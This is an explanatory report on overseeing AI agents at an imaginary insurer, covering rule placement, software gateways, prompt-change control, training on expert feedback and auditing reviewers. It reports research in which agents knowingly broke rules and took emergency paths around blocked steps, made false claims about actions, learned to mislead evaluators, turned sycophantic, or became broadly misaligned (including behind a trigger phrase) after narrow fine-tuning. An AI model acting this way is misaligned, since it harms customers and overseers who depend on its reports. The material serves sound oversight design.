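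For agents, the place where a rule appears can matter more than its wording. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. They tested 12 open models and averaged the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

| Where the agent found the rule | Ordinary run | Agent pushed to finish |
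|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The right-hand column shows runs in which the agent had instructions to finish the task and the software sent it back to work if it stopped early. The agents rarely broke a rule because they had overlooked it. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules in these runs, the agent had opened the relevant section before it first used a work tool. According to a model's review of 98 of the violations, the agent had written down the rule before breaking it in 87 of them. The reason the agents gave most often for breaking a rule was the user's goal.

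The agents had nobody to ask, so they could comply only by leaving the task unfinished. An agent that can send a question to an assessor might do better. But an insurer shouldn't assume that an agent with access to the claims manual will obey it, and should put the rules that apply to each task in the request for that task.

Some models are much more reliable than others, but a model's compliance on one kind of work is weak evidence of its compliance on another. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked in the better half of models in Lee and colleagues' test, where it broke document rules in only 5.7% of ordinary runs.

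### Rules that ordinary software enforces

If the insurer's payment system rejects every transfer above £5,000 that lacks an assessor's login, nothing in the prompt or the customer's letter can override that rule. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) shows the difference between instructing a model and restricting it. Agents based on 19 models worked with ten simulated business products, and 918 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer contained a violation, but no change reached any system because a software gateway blocked every attempt to write data.

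A real insurer can't block every change, because its agents need to make some changes to do their work. The gateway also didn't prevent false claims about actions or records, which were among the most common violations. An agent could still tell a customer that £6,000 is on its way after the insurer's payment system has blocked the payment. The insurer could deal with this by having the payment system, instead of the model, write the sentence that confirms a payment.

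A hard rule is also only as reliable as the information it uses. Suppose the software blocks a rejection letter unless the claim record lists the cause as "gradual leak". If the model filled in that field, the rule only checks that two of the model's outputs are consistent.

Agents may also get around a blocked step. Lee and colleagues had a model classify 178 violations. In the most common type, with 52 cases, the agent took an exception path, such as an emergency option, after the normal path was blocked. If the insurer's payment system has an "urgent payment" button that skips approval, that button should require a person's login too.

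### A broker for security searches

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a design that lets a model suggest work but not carry it out. The design is for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Analysts there search activity logs with a query language called KQL. A model can write these queries. They don't change the data, but they may refer to a column that doesn't exist, run up a large bill by searching too much data, or expose private information.

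Suppose an alert reports a suspicious scheduled task, meaning a program that someone has set to run at certain times. The design works like this:

1. The analyst selects the case and a time window, and describes what she suspects.
2. The model drafts a search plan, which the system cannot execute.
3. Software retrieves the approved template for scheduled-task searches and details of the available data, then fills in the permitted values.
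4. A broker, a program between the model and the logs, checks the analyst's permissions, the data source, the time and row limits, and any sensitive fields. It can approve, change or reject the query, or escalate it to a person.
5. If the query passes, a read-only connection runs it.
6. The analyst decides what the results mean. The system records every stage, from her request to her conclusion.

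The experts' judgement is mostly in the templates. Detection engineers, who design searches for signs of attack, own and test the templates, and the model can't replace a template with its own query. When the broker blocks a request, the record helps managers see whether the analyst asked for too much, the library lacks a template or the policy needs changing.

De La Cruz and colleagues have proposed this design but have not tested it in a working security centre. Their targets for a first offline test include at least 95% of queries matching the database's structure and 100% of planted unsafe requests being blocked. They recommend comparing the full system with queries that analysts write themselves, a fixed library of queries, and AI without a broker. The fixed library seems an especially important comparison, because approved templates might provide most of the benefit without a model.

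The broker can check whether a search is allowed, but not whether it is the right search. An approved query for scheduled tasks may run correctly and find nothing if the attacker didn't use one, which could falsely reassure the analyst. The design also excludes actions such as disabling an account, which De La Cruz and colleagues say need separate governance. An insurer could use the same approved templates and permission checks for payments, but it would need stricter approval because payments are hard to reverse.

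### Controlling changes to the prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X. In a post included in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May had caused the replies. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI already required reviews of prompt changes, but said that someone had circumvented the process.

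xAI then announced three steps, according to IT-Online. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to problems that its automated systems missed. The Decoder notes that xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a similar change in February.

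This is xAI's own account, and the company did not name the person responsible. If it is accurate, one person could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics without a colleague's approval. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see the wording, but they would have to test the prompts to know their effects. The insurer can better protect itself by having its software load only versions the owner has approved, so that nobody can edit the live text.

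A properly authorised change can also do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The change passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained about declining quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release.

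Two unrelated product changes had also caused problems around that time, which made the complaints harder to trace. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes this prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release. The insurer could try a new version on 5% of claims first and avoid changing the release rule in the same week.

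### How better rules change the reviewer's job

Good instructions and hard rules remove the errors that experts know how to describe, so reviewers see fewer errors and get less practice at finding them. Suppose the model drafts 300 refusals a week, 30 of them are wrong, and assessors catch 80% of those errors. Six wrong refusals go out. The insurer then improves its rules, and only three refusals a week are wrong. Even if the assessors became complacent and caught none of them, fewer wrong refusals would go out than before, so the new rules would still be an improvement.

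Review becomes much less productive, though. Checking 300 refusals still takes 100 hours. Before the change, assessors caught 24 errors in that time, or about one every four hours. Now the 300 refusals contain only three errors, so an assessor would see one about every 33 hours, and their attention might fall. If they catch 40% of the errors, which is only a guess, they will catch one every 83 hours.

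The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to recognise. Senior assessors who wrote the rules and now review the letters may overlook the same unusual circumstances both times. A wrong letter looks more convincing once software has ensured that it quotes the policy accurately and includes the right paragraphs. Before these checks, a missing quotation might have prompted the assessor to open the file.

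A prompt change can move errors to decisions that nobody reviews. In the worked example, the original instructions led to wrong refusals of burst-pipe claims, and an assessor reads every refusal. The correction caused the model to approve claims for gradual leaks, which the policy excludes. The insurer releases payments under £500 without review and checks only some of the larger ones, so many of these errors would go unreviewed. The assessors would see fewer bad refusals and override fewer drafts, and the team might conclude that the correction had worked.

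The owner should therefore compare the types of error as well as their number before approving a version, then tell reviewers what to look for. In the example, the owner could have an assessor check every payment for a leak during the first few weeks. (A later section covers when to repeat the other tests.)

### When to write a rule and when to review the case

A rule is better than case-by-case review when an error is common, has a known cause and is easy to describe. If letters often omit the customer's right to appeal, a fixed paragraph stating that right solves the problem, and assessors can stop checking for the omission. Prompt controls also suit small payments, which nobody reviews before they go out, and the many steps an agent takes between approvals.

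Case review is better than a written rule when the right answer depends on unusual facts or on information that isn't in the file. An insurer may have a rule against paying for damage to an empty house, but the house may be empty because the claimant has been in hospital for two months. Experts could keep adding exceptions to the prompt, but the model is less likely to follow every instruction in a longer prompt. It is usually safer to have software send all claims for empty houses to an assessor.

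Some instructions only appear to control the model. "Be careful" and "follow every rule" describe an attitude, and it is hard to test whether the model has adopted it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that explicitly encouraging models to follow instructions better did not improve their performance, and that some persona prompts reduced a measure of reliability by up to 8.2%. "Ask an assessor if you are unsure" depends on the model recognising its own errors, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave very high confidence to nearly all its answers in Sánchez's study.

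The insurer can check whether an instruction affects the model's output by deleting it and running the test set again, as Anthropic does with its own prompts. If the test set has no cases that the instruction applies to, the assessors can write some. If the results are the same without the instruction, the insurer shouldn't list that instruction as a safeguard when an auditor asks how it controls the model.

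## Training the model on expert judgement

Assessors can often pick the better of two letters without being able to write down every rule they used. Prompt instructions can't capture that kind of judgement, but training can, because it works from examples and choices. The imaginary insurer can't retrain its current vendor's model, but it could switch to a vendor that offers fine-tuning or run an open-weight model itself. Otherwise, its assessors will still be reviewing drafts from a model that the vendor trained on other people's judgement.

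### From expert answers to a reward model

Training on expert judgement usually takes four steps:

1. **Expert answers.** Assessors write the letters they would have sent on several thousand old claims. The developer fine-tunes the model on them, adjusting its weights so that each fragment of the assessor's letter becomes more probable, given the claim and the letter so far.
2. **Comparisons.** The model writes two letters for the same claim, and an assessor picks the better one.
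3. **Reward model.** The developer trains a second model to give each letter a number, called its reward, so that letters assessors picked tend to score higher than letters they rejected.
4. **Optimisation.** The first model writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring letters more likely. No assessor reads the letters at this stage, so any mistake in the reward model passes straight into the main model.

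Developers often combine several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and the relative weight it gives these signals shapes how the model behaves.

The reward model rests on a formula for the probability that an expert prefers letter a to letter b:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

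Here r(a) and r(b) are the two rewards, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that assessors will pick each letter half the time. If letter a's reward is 2 points higher than letter b's, it predicts that they will pick letter a 88% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the assessors' recorded choices as probable as possible, so whether a letter is right affects the calculation only through those choices.

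### What a 60% preference does

Suppose hurried assessors compare two letters about a burst-pipe claim. One is clumsy but correctly pays the claim, and the other is polished but wrongly refuses it. If they prefer the polished letter in 60% of comparisons, the reward model fits their choices best when sigmoid(score gap) = 0.60, so it scores the wrong letter higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Collecting 10,000 more comparisons from equally hurried assessors would only estimate the same gap more precisely. If assessors with time to open the file preferred the correct letter in 90% of comparisons, the model would score that letter higher by ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2.

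A gap of 0.41 sounds small, but optimisation can magnify it. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its earlier behaviour, and they choose the penalty's strength, β. In the ideal solution to this problem, training multiplies the odds of the wrong letter against the right one by e^(gap/β). The table shows the result for a model that could write only these two letters and wrote the wrong one 20% of the time before training:

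| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Wrong letter after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and a real model can write countless different letters. But the example shows how a model can come to write one letter almost every time even when the experts were split. In the last row, the right letter won 40% of the comparisons, but the model almost stopped writing it.

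### Scoring with rubrics

Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another model judge each answer against it. Most of the marks in the insurer's rubric might be for applying the right exclusion and dealing with the plumber's report. Polished writing would earn marks only if someone included it as a criterion.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how this works for medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, with labels such as "essential", "optional" or "pitfall". The training software can add up the weighted items, or the judge can read the whole rubric and give one score. Expert-written rubrics were too scarce, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics from reference answers.

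Model-written rubrics are a weaker substitute for expert ones. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions, cites a benchmark that showed a persistent gap between the two. It tries to narrow the gap by having several models write criteria independently and looking for the ones they agree on. This reduces dependence on any one model but can't remove a mistake they all share.

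*Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses criteria that physicians have validated for individual cases into general principles. It uses these principles as a reward in training and also gives them to the model as guidance when the model answers. An insurer with a closed model could try using the principles as guidance straight away.

Even a good rubric depends on the judge that applies it. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges may give high marks for a criterion when the response doesn't contain the required information. Such errors can reinforce the wrong answers under GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the model writes four letters that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, an average of 0.575, but the judge gave the last letter 0.2 of its score for discussing a plumber's report that it never mentions.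 Its correct score is 0.5, below the corrected average of 0.525, so training should make it less likely. Because of the judge's error, training encourages that letter more than any other.

The insurer could check its judge by deleting the sentence that satisfies a criterion and seeing whether the marks fall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also uses public medical benchmarks to study rubric training that rewards the wrong thing, and warns that its models are not validated for clinical use.

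### A teaching chatbot short of expert examples

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of three developers building a chatbot to advise university staff on teaching. One researcher joined the team, observed its work for about 70 hours, and interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants whose advice the chatbot was meant to reproduce.

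The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because it would have required consent and might have made staff less willing to talk openly. They then recorded staged conversations, but found only four participants, and the transcripts needed heavy editing. Finally, they built a program that played an instructor with a teaching problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed their advice to it and produced over 130 dialogues.

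The team judged the dialogues with experts useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning. It generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them and trained the chatbot on the combined set. The team did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so it looked only at what the chatbot wrote after training. Synthetic dialogues outnumbered those with experts by more than seven to one, so any misunderstanding of the consultants' advice could have appeared hundreds of times. Asking a consultant to read even 50 of them would have been an easy precaution.

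Developers and experts wrote the evaluation criteria together. The developers' first draft, based on online guidance, was too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. The experts edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with the scores a model judge had given them. Some lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. The experts couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, and most of their edits were minor.

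Experts found it tedious to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason for each. The developers took over the scoring, believing they had learned how the experts would judge, and adjusted the model judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the human rankings. Adding something else to the prompt could still change the judge's scores.

If nearly every answer got full marks on a criterion, the team considered that criterion less important and tried another. This makes sense for telling two chatbots apart, but the insurer shouldn't do the same, because even if nearly every letter tells the customer how to appeal, the few that don't may be the ones that matter.

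Experts also tired of providing the data. One expert could manage only two or three dialogues in a sitting and picked the more interesting problems to stay engaged. Choosing problems this way could leave a model with too few examples of routine cases, which will make up most of its work.

The same expert said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," and worried about helping to train a replacement. The experts were more comfortable because the project belonged to their own university, and said they would have been less willing to help a commercial one. The insurer's assessors would also have reason to worry, and an assessor who expects to lose her job to the model has little incentive to write her best letters for it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms say whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and that teams limit reuse.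 They also want experts to keep reviewing any synthetic examples. Their study covers one team and did not examine the chatbot in use, so it can't show whether more expert involvement would have produced better advice.

### When experts disagree

Giving an answer one reward assumes that experts broadly agree about it. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, provides a test of this. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 186 physicians judged whether answers met the criteria, usually two to a case, and disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They passed 77% of answers overall, and pairs passing answers at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore agreed more often than expected by chance, but by a smaller margin than the 77.5% agreement rate suggests on its own.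 Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about hedging to 30% for criteria about seeking more context, and was 26% for emergency referrals.

Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

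Much of the disagreement was consistent, with some psychiatrists regularly giving higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. Averaging the ratings hides these differences. A 5 and a 1 average to 3, and so do two 3s, but only the second pair of raters agree that the answer is mediocre. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that preserve disagreement.

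Clinicians can also agree quite well on a related task. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and a model judge using the same rubric reached 0.81 agreement with their majority view.

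The two studies used different statistics, so the 0.77 and the 0.295 aren't directly comparable. The most likely reason for such a large difference is the clinicians' form, which had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians also trained together and received feedback between batches. All six worked for Spring Health, which employs the researchers and developed the test. They may share its view of good practice, and clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

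Specific questions can leave out the points on which experts disagree. Before paying for thousands of comparisons, an insurer could have three assessors separately judge the same 50 letters. If they disagree because one missed a document, better instructions or more time should help. If they disagree about how readily to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, averaging their ratings would set the insurer's policy by accident. The claims manager should settle that question and tell the assessors, or keep such claims out of the training data and send them to a person.

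### Why training does not remove opacity

Training changes what a model does without showing anyone what it learned. Suppose the insurer's 5,000 example letters pay nearly every claim that came with photographs, because customers with sudden, visible damage tend to send them. The model could learn to pay when the evidence shows sudden damage, or to pay when there is a photograph. Both rules reproduce the examples, so the insurer can't tell from the training score which one the model learned. It would need test claims on which the rules differ, such as photographs of a slow leak, and it would only think to collect them if it already suspected the problem.

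Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave harmful advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

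The effect disappeared when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. An expert who checked only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so a test without that phrase would have missed the misbehaviour.

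Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of change by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All these datasets were deliberately bad, whereas most of an insurer's old letters are presumably sound. Harmless data can have side effects too, though they seem milder. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary examples made models somewhat more willing to carry out harmful requests.

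Researchers can see and reverse these changes to some extent. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside a model that accompanied the broad misbehaviour, and showed that a little further training on good examples could largely undo it. A customer who fine-tunes through a vendor's service can't inspect those patterns, but can test behaviour that the training didn't cover. The insurer should check whether the model still protects customers' personal details, reports missing documents and follows the rules in its prompt, as well as whether it decides old claims correctly. It should also repeat the test of its release rule.

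### How training changes the errors reviewers see

Suppose the model writes 100 wrong letters a month, of which assessors catch 80. The insurer trains the model on their corrections, which removes nine in ten errors of the kinds they catch. The training does not reduce the 20 they miss, because those letters entered the training data as good ones. The model now writes 28 wrong letters a month, of which the assessors catch eight.

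Customers still receive 20 wrong letters. The assessors' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 29%, although they are as careful as ever, and overrides have fallen by 90%. As after a prompt change, a drop in overrides doesn't prove that fewer errors reach customers. Training has saved the assessors from correcting 72 letters, but most of the remaining errors are ones that this group of assessors can't see.

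Training a model on the assessors' decisions can make a paired-error audit out of date, because the model may learn the assessors' mistakes, so that it and the assessors are more often wrong on the same claims. Letters judged by a separate panel, or checked against facts that emerged later, would make better training data and a better test.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF hardly improved the model's answers but raised evaluators' false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, by 24 percentage points on question answering and 18 on programming.

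The experiment used models with about seven billion weights, which are small by current standards. The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question answering, and ten students who knew the programming language Python, so most were not domain experts. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. An assessor with 20 minutes and the full file is in a better position to judge.

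The result also depended on the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and false approvals rose far less. This is encouraging for tasks with a reliable answer key, which the insurer has for sums and dates but not for most judgements about evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the findings in a post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The questions were about long stories, but the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for an answer. The reward model received none of the story, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly while still learning to write arguments that the reward model scored highly. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems short.

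In one of the three setups, the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two setups, so they have not shown that false approvals would stay level. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, but the paper doesn't mention this.

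The 24 and 18 points are therefore poor estimates of what a well-run training process does to reviewers. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, both in theory and because training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. The dispute also suggests giving the insurer's assessors the claim files when they compare letters, because otherwise the insurer will train the model to write letters that sound right to people who can't check them.

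### OpenAI's April 2025 release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

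OpenAI tested several changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreeable but misleading answer loses 1.0 point on the main reward and gains 1.5 on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the answer loses 0.5 points overall. If the weights are equal, it gains 0.25, and training starts to encourage it.

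The automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers were experienced model designers rather than specialists in medicine or law. But some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

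The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

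OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is a rough measurement or testers' impressions and the user trial goes well. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch.

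The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured whether users liked the answers, which is what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. An insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its model on customers' ratings and then evaluated the letters by customer satisfaction, since customers tend to be happiest when the insurer pays. The insurer also needs a procedure for handling vague objections from experienced assessors. The manager could delay the release for a week, ask which letters seemed wrong, and have the team look for similar ones.

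### Careless approvals as training data

Unlike someone who clicks a thumbs-up, an assessor who approves a letter may not realise that she is giving feedback. She may think she is only sending the letter, but her approval can become training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired reviewer may accept any fluent rationale, and that a developer who counts the reviewer's approvals as successes will train the next model on them.

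A variant of the preference formula shows how much information this loses. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict approval, with P(approve) = sigmoid(r). If a careful assessor approves 95% of correct letters and 20% of wrong ones, the best fit gives correct letters a reward of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and wrong ones ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39, a gap of 4.33. If a tired assessor approves 95% of correct letters and 90% of wrong ones, the gap is only 0.75. If a confident tone adds 1.0 to any letter's reward, a model trained on the tired assessor's approvals gives a confident wrong letter a higher reward than a plain correct one, while a model trained on the careful assessor's approvals still gives it a much lower reward.

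Real approvals can be uninformative. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, only 14% of its paid testers refused it. A developer who treated every response except a refusal as a sign of good work would have taught the model, in 86% of cases, that the dangerous command was acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues think that training on quick approvals could create a feedback loop. It would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to skim, and these would make the next round of reviews quicker still. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as a measure of careful review. They have not tested this prediction on a working system. They suggest watching for the problem by checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

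They also say that preference-based training can support oversight only if someone audits approvals against an independent measure of quality. The insurer could start with planted errors and exclude from the training data all approvals from any session in which the assessor missed one. Decisions that assessors recorded before opening the draft are better training data than approvals. So are the auditor's own decisions, provided she decides each claim before reading the letter.

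Such data will be scarce. An auditor may produce 100 decisions in a month while assessors click "approve" thousands of times, and a development team under pressure will want to train on the clicks. A vendor may want to as well, so the insurer should check whether the contract allows this before connecting its approval screen to the vendor's system.

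## Tracking review and acting on recurring errors

The insurer can use an auditor's 100 decisions a month to check whether its review works, though they may be too few to train a model on. Organisations often collect such evidence but do little with it. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing controls tend to detect or document problems in one part of the work, and rarely connect those findings to the people accountable for the system.

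### What to record for each case

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes reducing every exchange between an expert and an AI to eight fields: the task, the AI's recommendation, its stated reasons, the harm an error could do, a score for how well the recommendation fits the organisation's policies, a score for how well the evidence supports the reasons, whether the expert overrode the recommendation, and what she used instead. Software fills in the fields, so experts don't have to.

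The two scores can differ. For example, a refusal may follow the imaginary insurer's rule on gradual leaks even though nothing in the file suggests that the leak was gradual. However, a language model gives both scores, so one opaque model is scoring another, as Tempest-Walters acknowledges. Later research will need to test whether the scores predict real harm. Until then, the insurer could use them to choose cases to review, but not to count errors.

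The insurer should also record:

- the versions of the model, the instructions and the release rule;
- why the case went to an assessor, or why the software released it;
- what the assessor decided before she opened the draft, if she did so;
- which documents she opened, and for how long;
- her reason, for approvals as well as overrides;
- any error that came to light later, how serious it was and how long it took to find.

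*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with a model as well as when they disagree. It is hard to give a specific reason, such as "sudden burst, plumber's report on page 30", without opening the file. The last item on the list comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which suggests that companies record what kind of review each output had, whether an AI helped the reviewer, and what defects people found afterwards.

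### What a low override rate can mean

If assessors override 2% of drafts, the model may be very good or the assessors may barely be reading. The rate combines three things that the insurer doesn't know:

override rate = (share of drafts that are wrong × share of those that assessors catch) + (share of drafts that are right × share of those that assessors wrongly reject)

For example, two teams might each review 1,000 drafts and override 20. The insurer also plants 50 known errors in each team's work. Team A catches 45 of them (90%) and Team B catches 15 (30%). The 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 96% and 19% to 44%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

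If planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and all of Team A's overrides were right, its 1,000 drafts contained about 22 errors (20/0.90). There are two possible explanations for Team B's overrides:

| Per 1,000 drafts | Team A | Team B, if all its overrides were right | Team B, if its drafts were as good as Team A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 22 | 67 | 22 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 20 | 20 | 7 |
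| Good drafts rejected | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong drafts sent out | 2 | 47 | 15 |

A second review can show which explanation is right. A senior assessor decides Team B's 20 overridden claims again, along with 200 it approved, without seeing the draft or the team's decision. She would expect to find nine or ten wrong approvals and no wrong overrides in the middle column's case, and about three wrong approvals and 13 wrong overrides in the last column's case. Team B may have harder claims in the first case, but in the second it is rejecting good letters and missing bad ones.

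Time per case is a warning sign that is easier to track. If checking a refusal takes about 20 minutes and Team B's median is two, its assessors are not reading the files. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, because a draft can stay open while nobody is working on it. Assessors can also put real effort into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

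Reviewers can also check less when they believe the model is rarely wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another model. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it missed no errors. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole difference came from checking less. People may behave differently, but a manager who tells a team that the new model is almost never wrong should watch how many files the team opens afterwards.

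To find out why Team B misses errors, the insurer can give it some claims without the model's drafts. If the team's assessors decide those correctly, they know the job and are probably deferring to the model or rushing. If not, they need training.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in software security, treats anyone who never overrides a model with a known error rate as not reviewing. A high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends reading cases as well as counting them. If managers reward overrides, assessors can raise their correction rate by rewording letters that were already good.

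### Choosing errors to plant

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the insurer plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error.

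These results come from AI reviewers, but an assessor who reads only the letter can't see what it leaves out either. So the insurer should plant omissions, report the catch rate for each kind of error, and compare teams on the same set. The best source of errors to plant is mistakes the model has made, though even these will overrepresent errors that someone has already noticed. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

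Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because people tend to find a larger share of what they are searching for when it is common. Planting a few a week over several months would be closer to ordinary work. The software must stop every planted draft before it reaches a customer, whatever the assessor decides. Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when.

### The blind spot and the random audit

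Planted errors and second reviews test the assessors only on drafts that reach them. If the release rule lets through a wrong payment that the model was confident about, no assessor sees it, so it never appears in the override records. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends both on which outputs reach the reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are.

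*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted case review in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when they added ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because it also found errors in unflagged cases. The simulation included no real reviewers, and its results depend on assumptions such as how often reviewers correct a flagged error.

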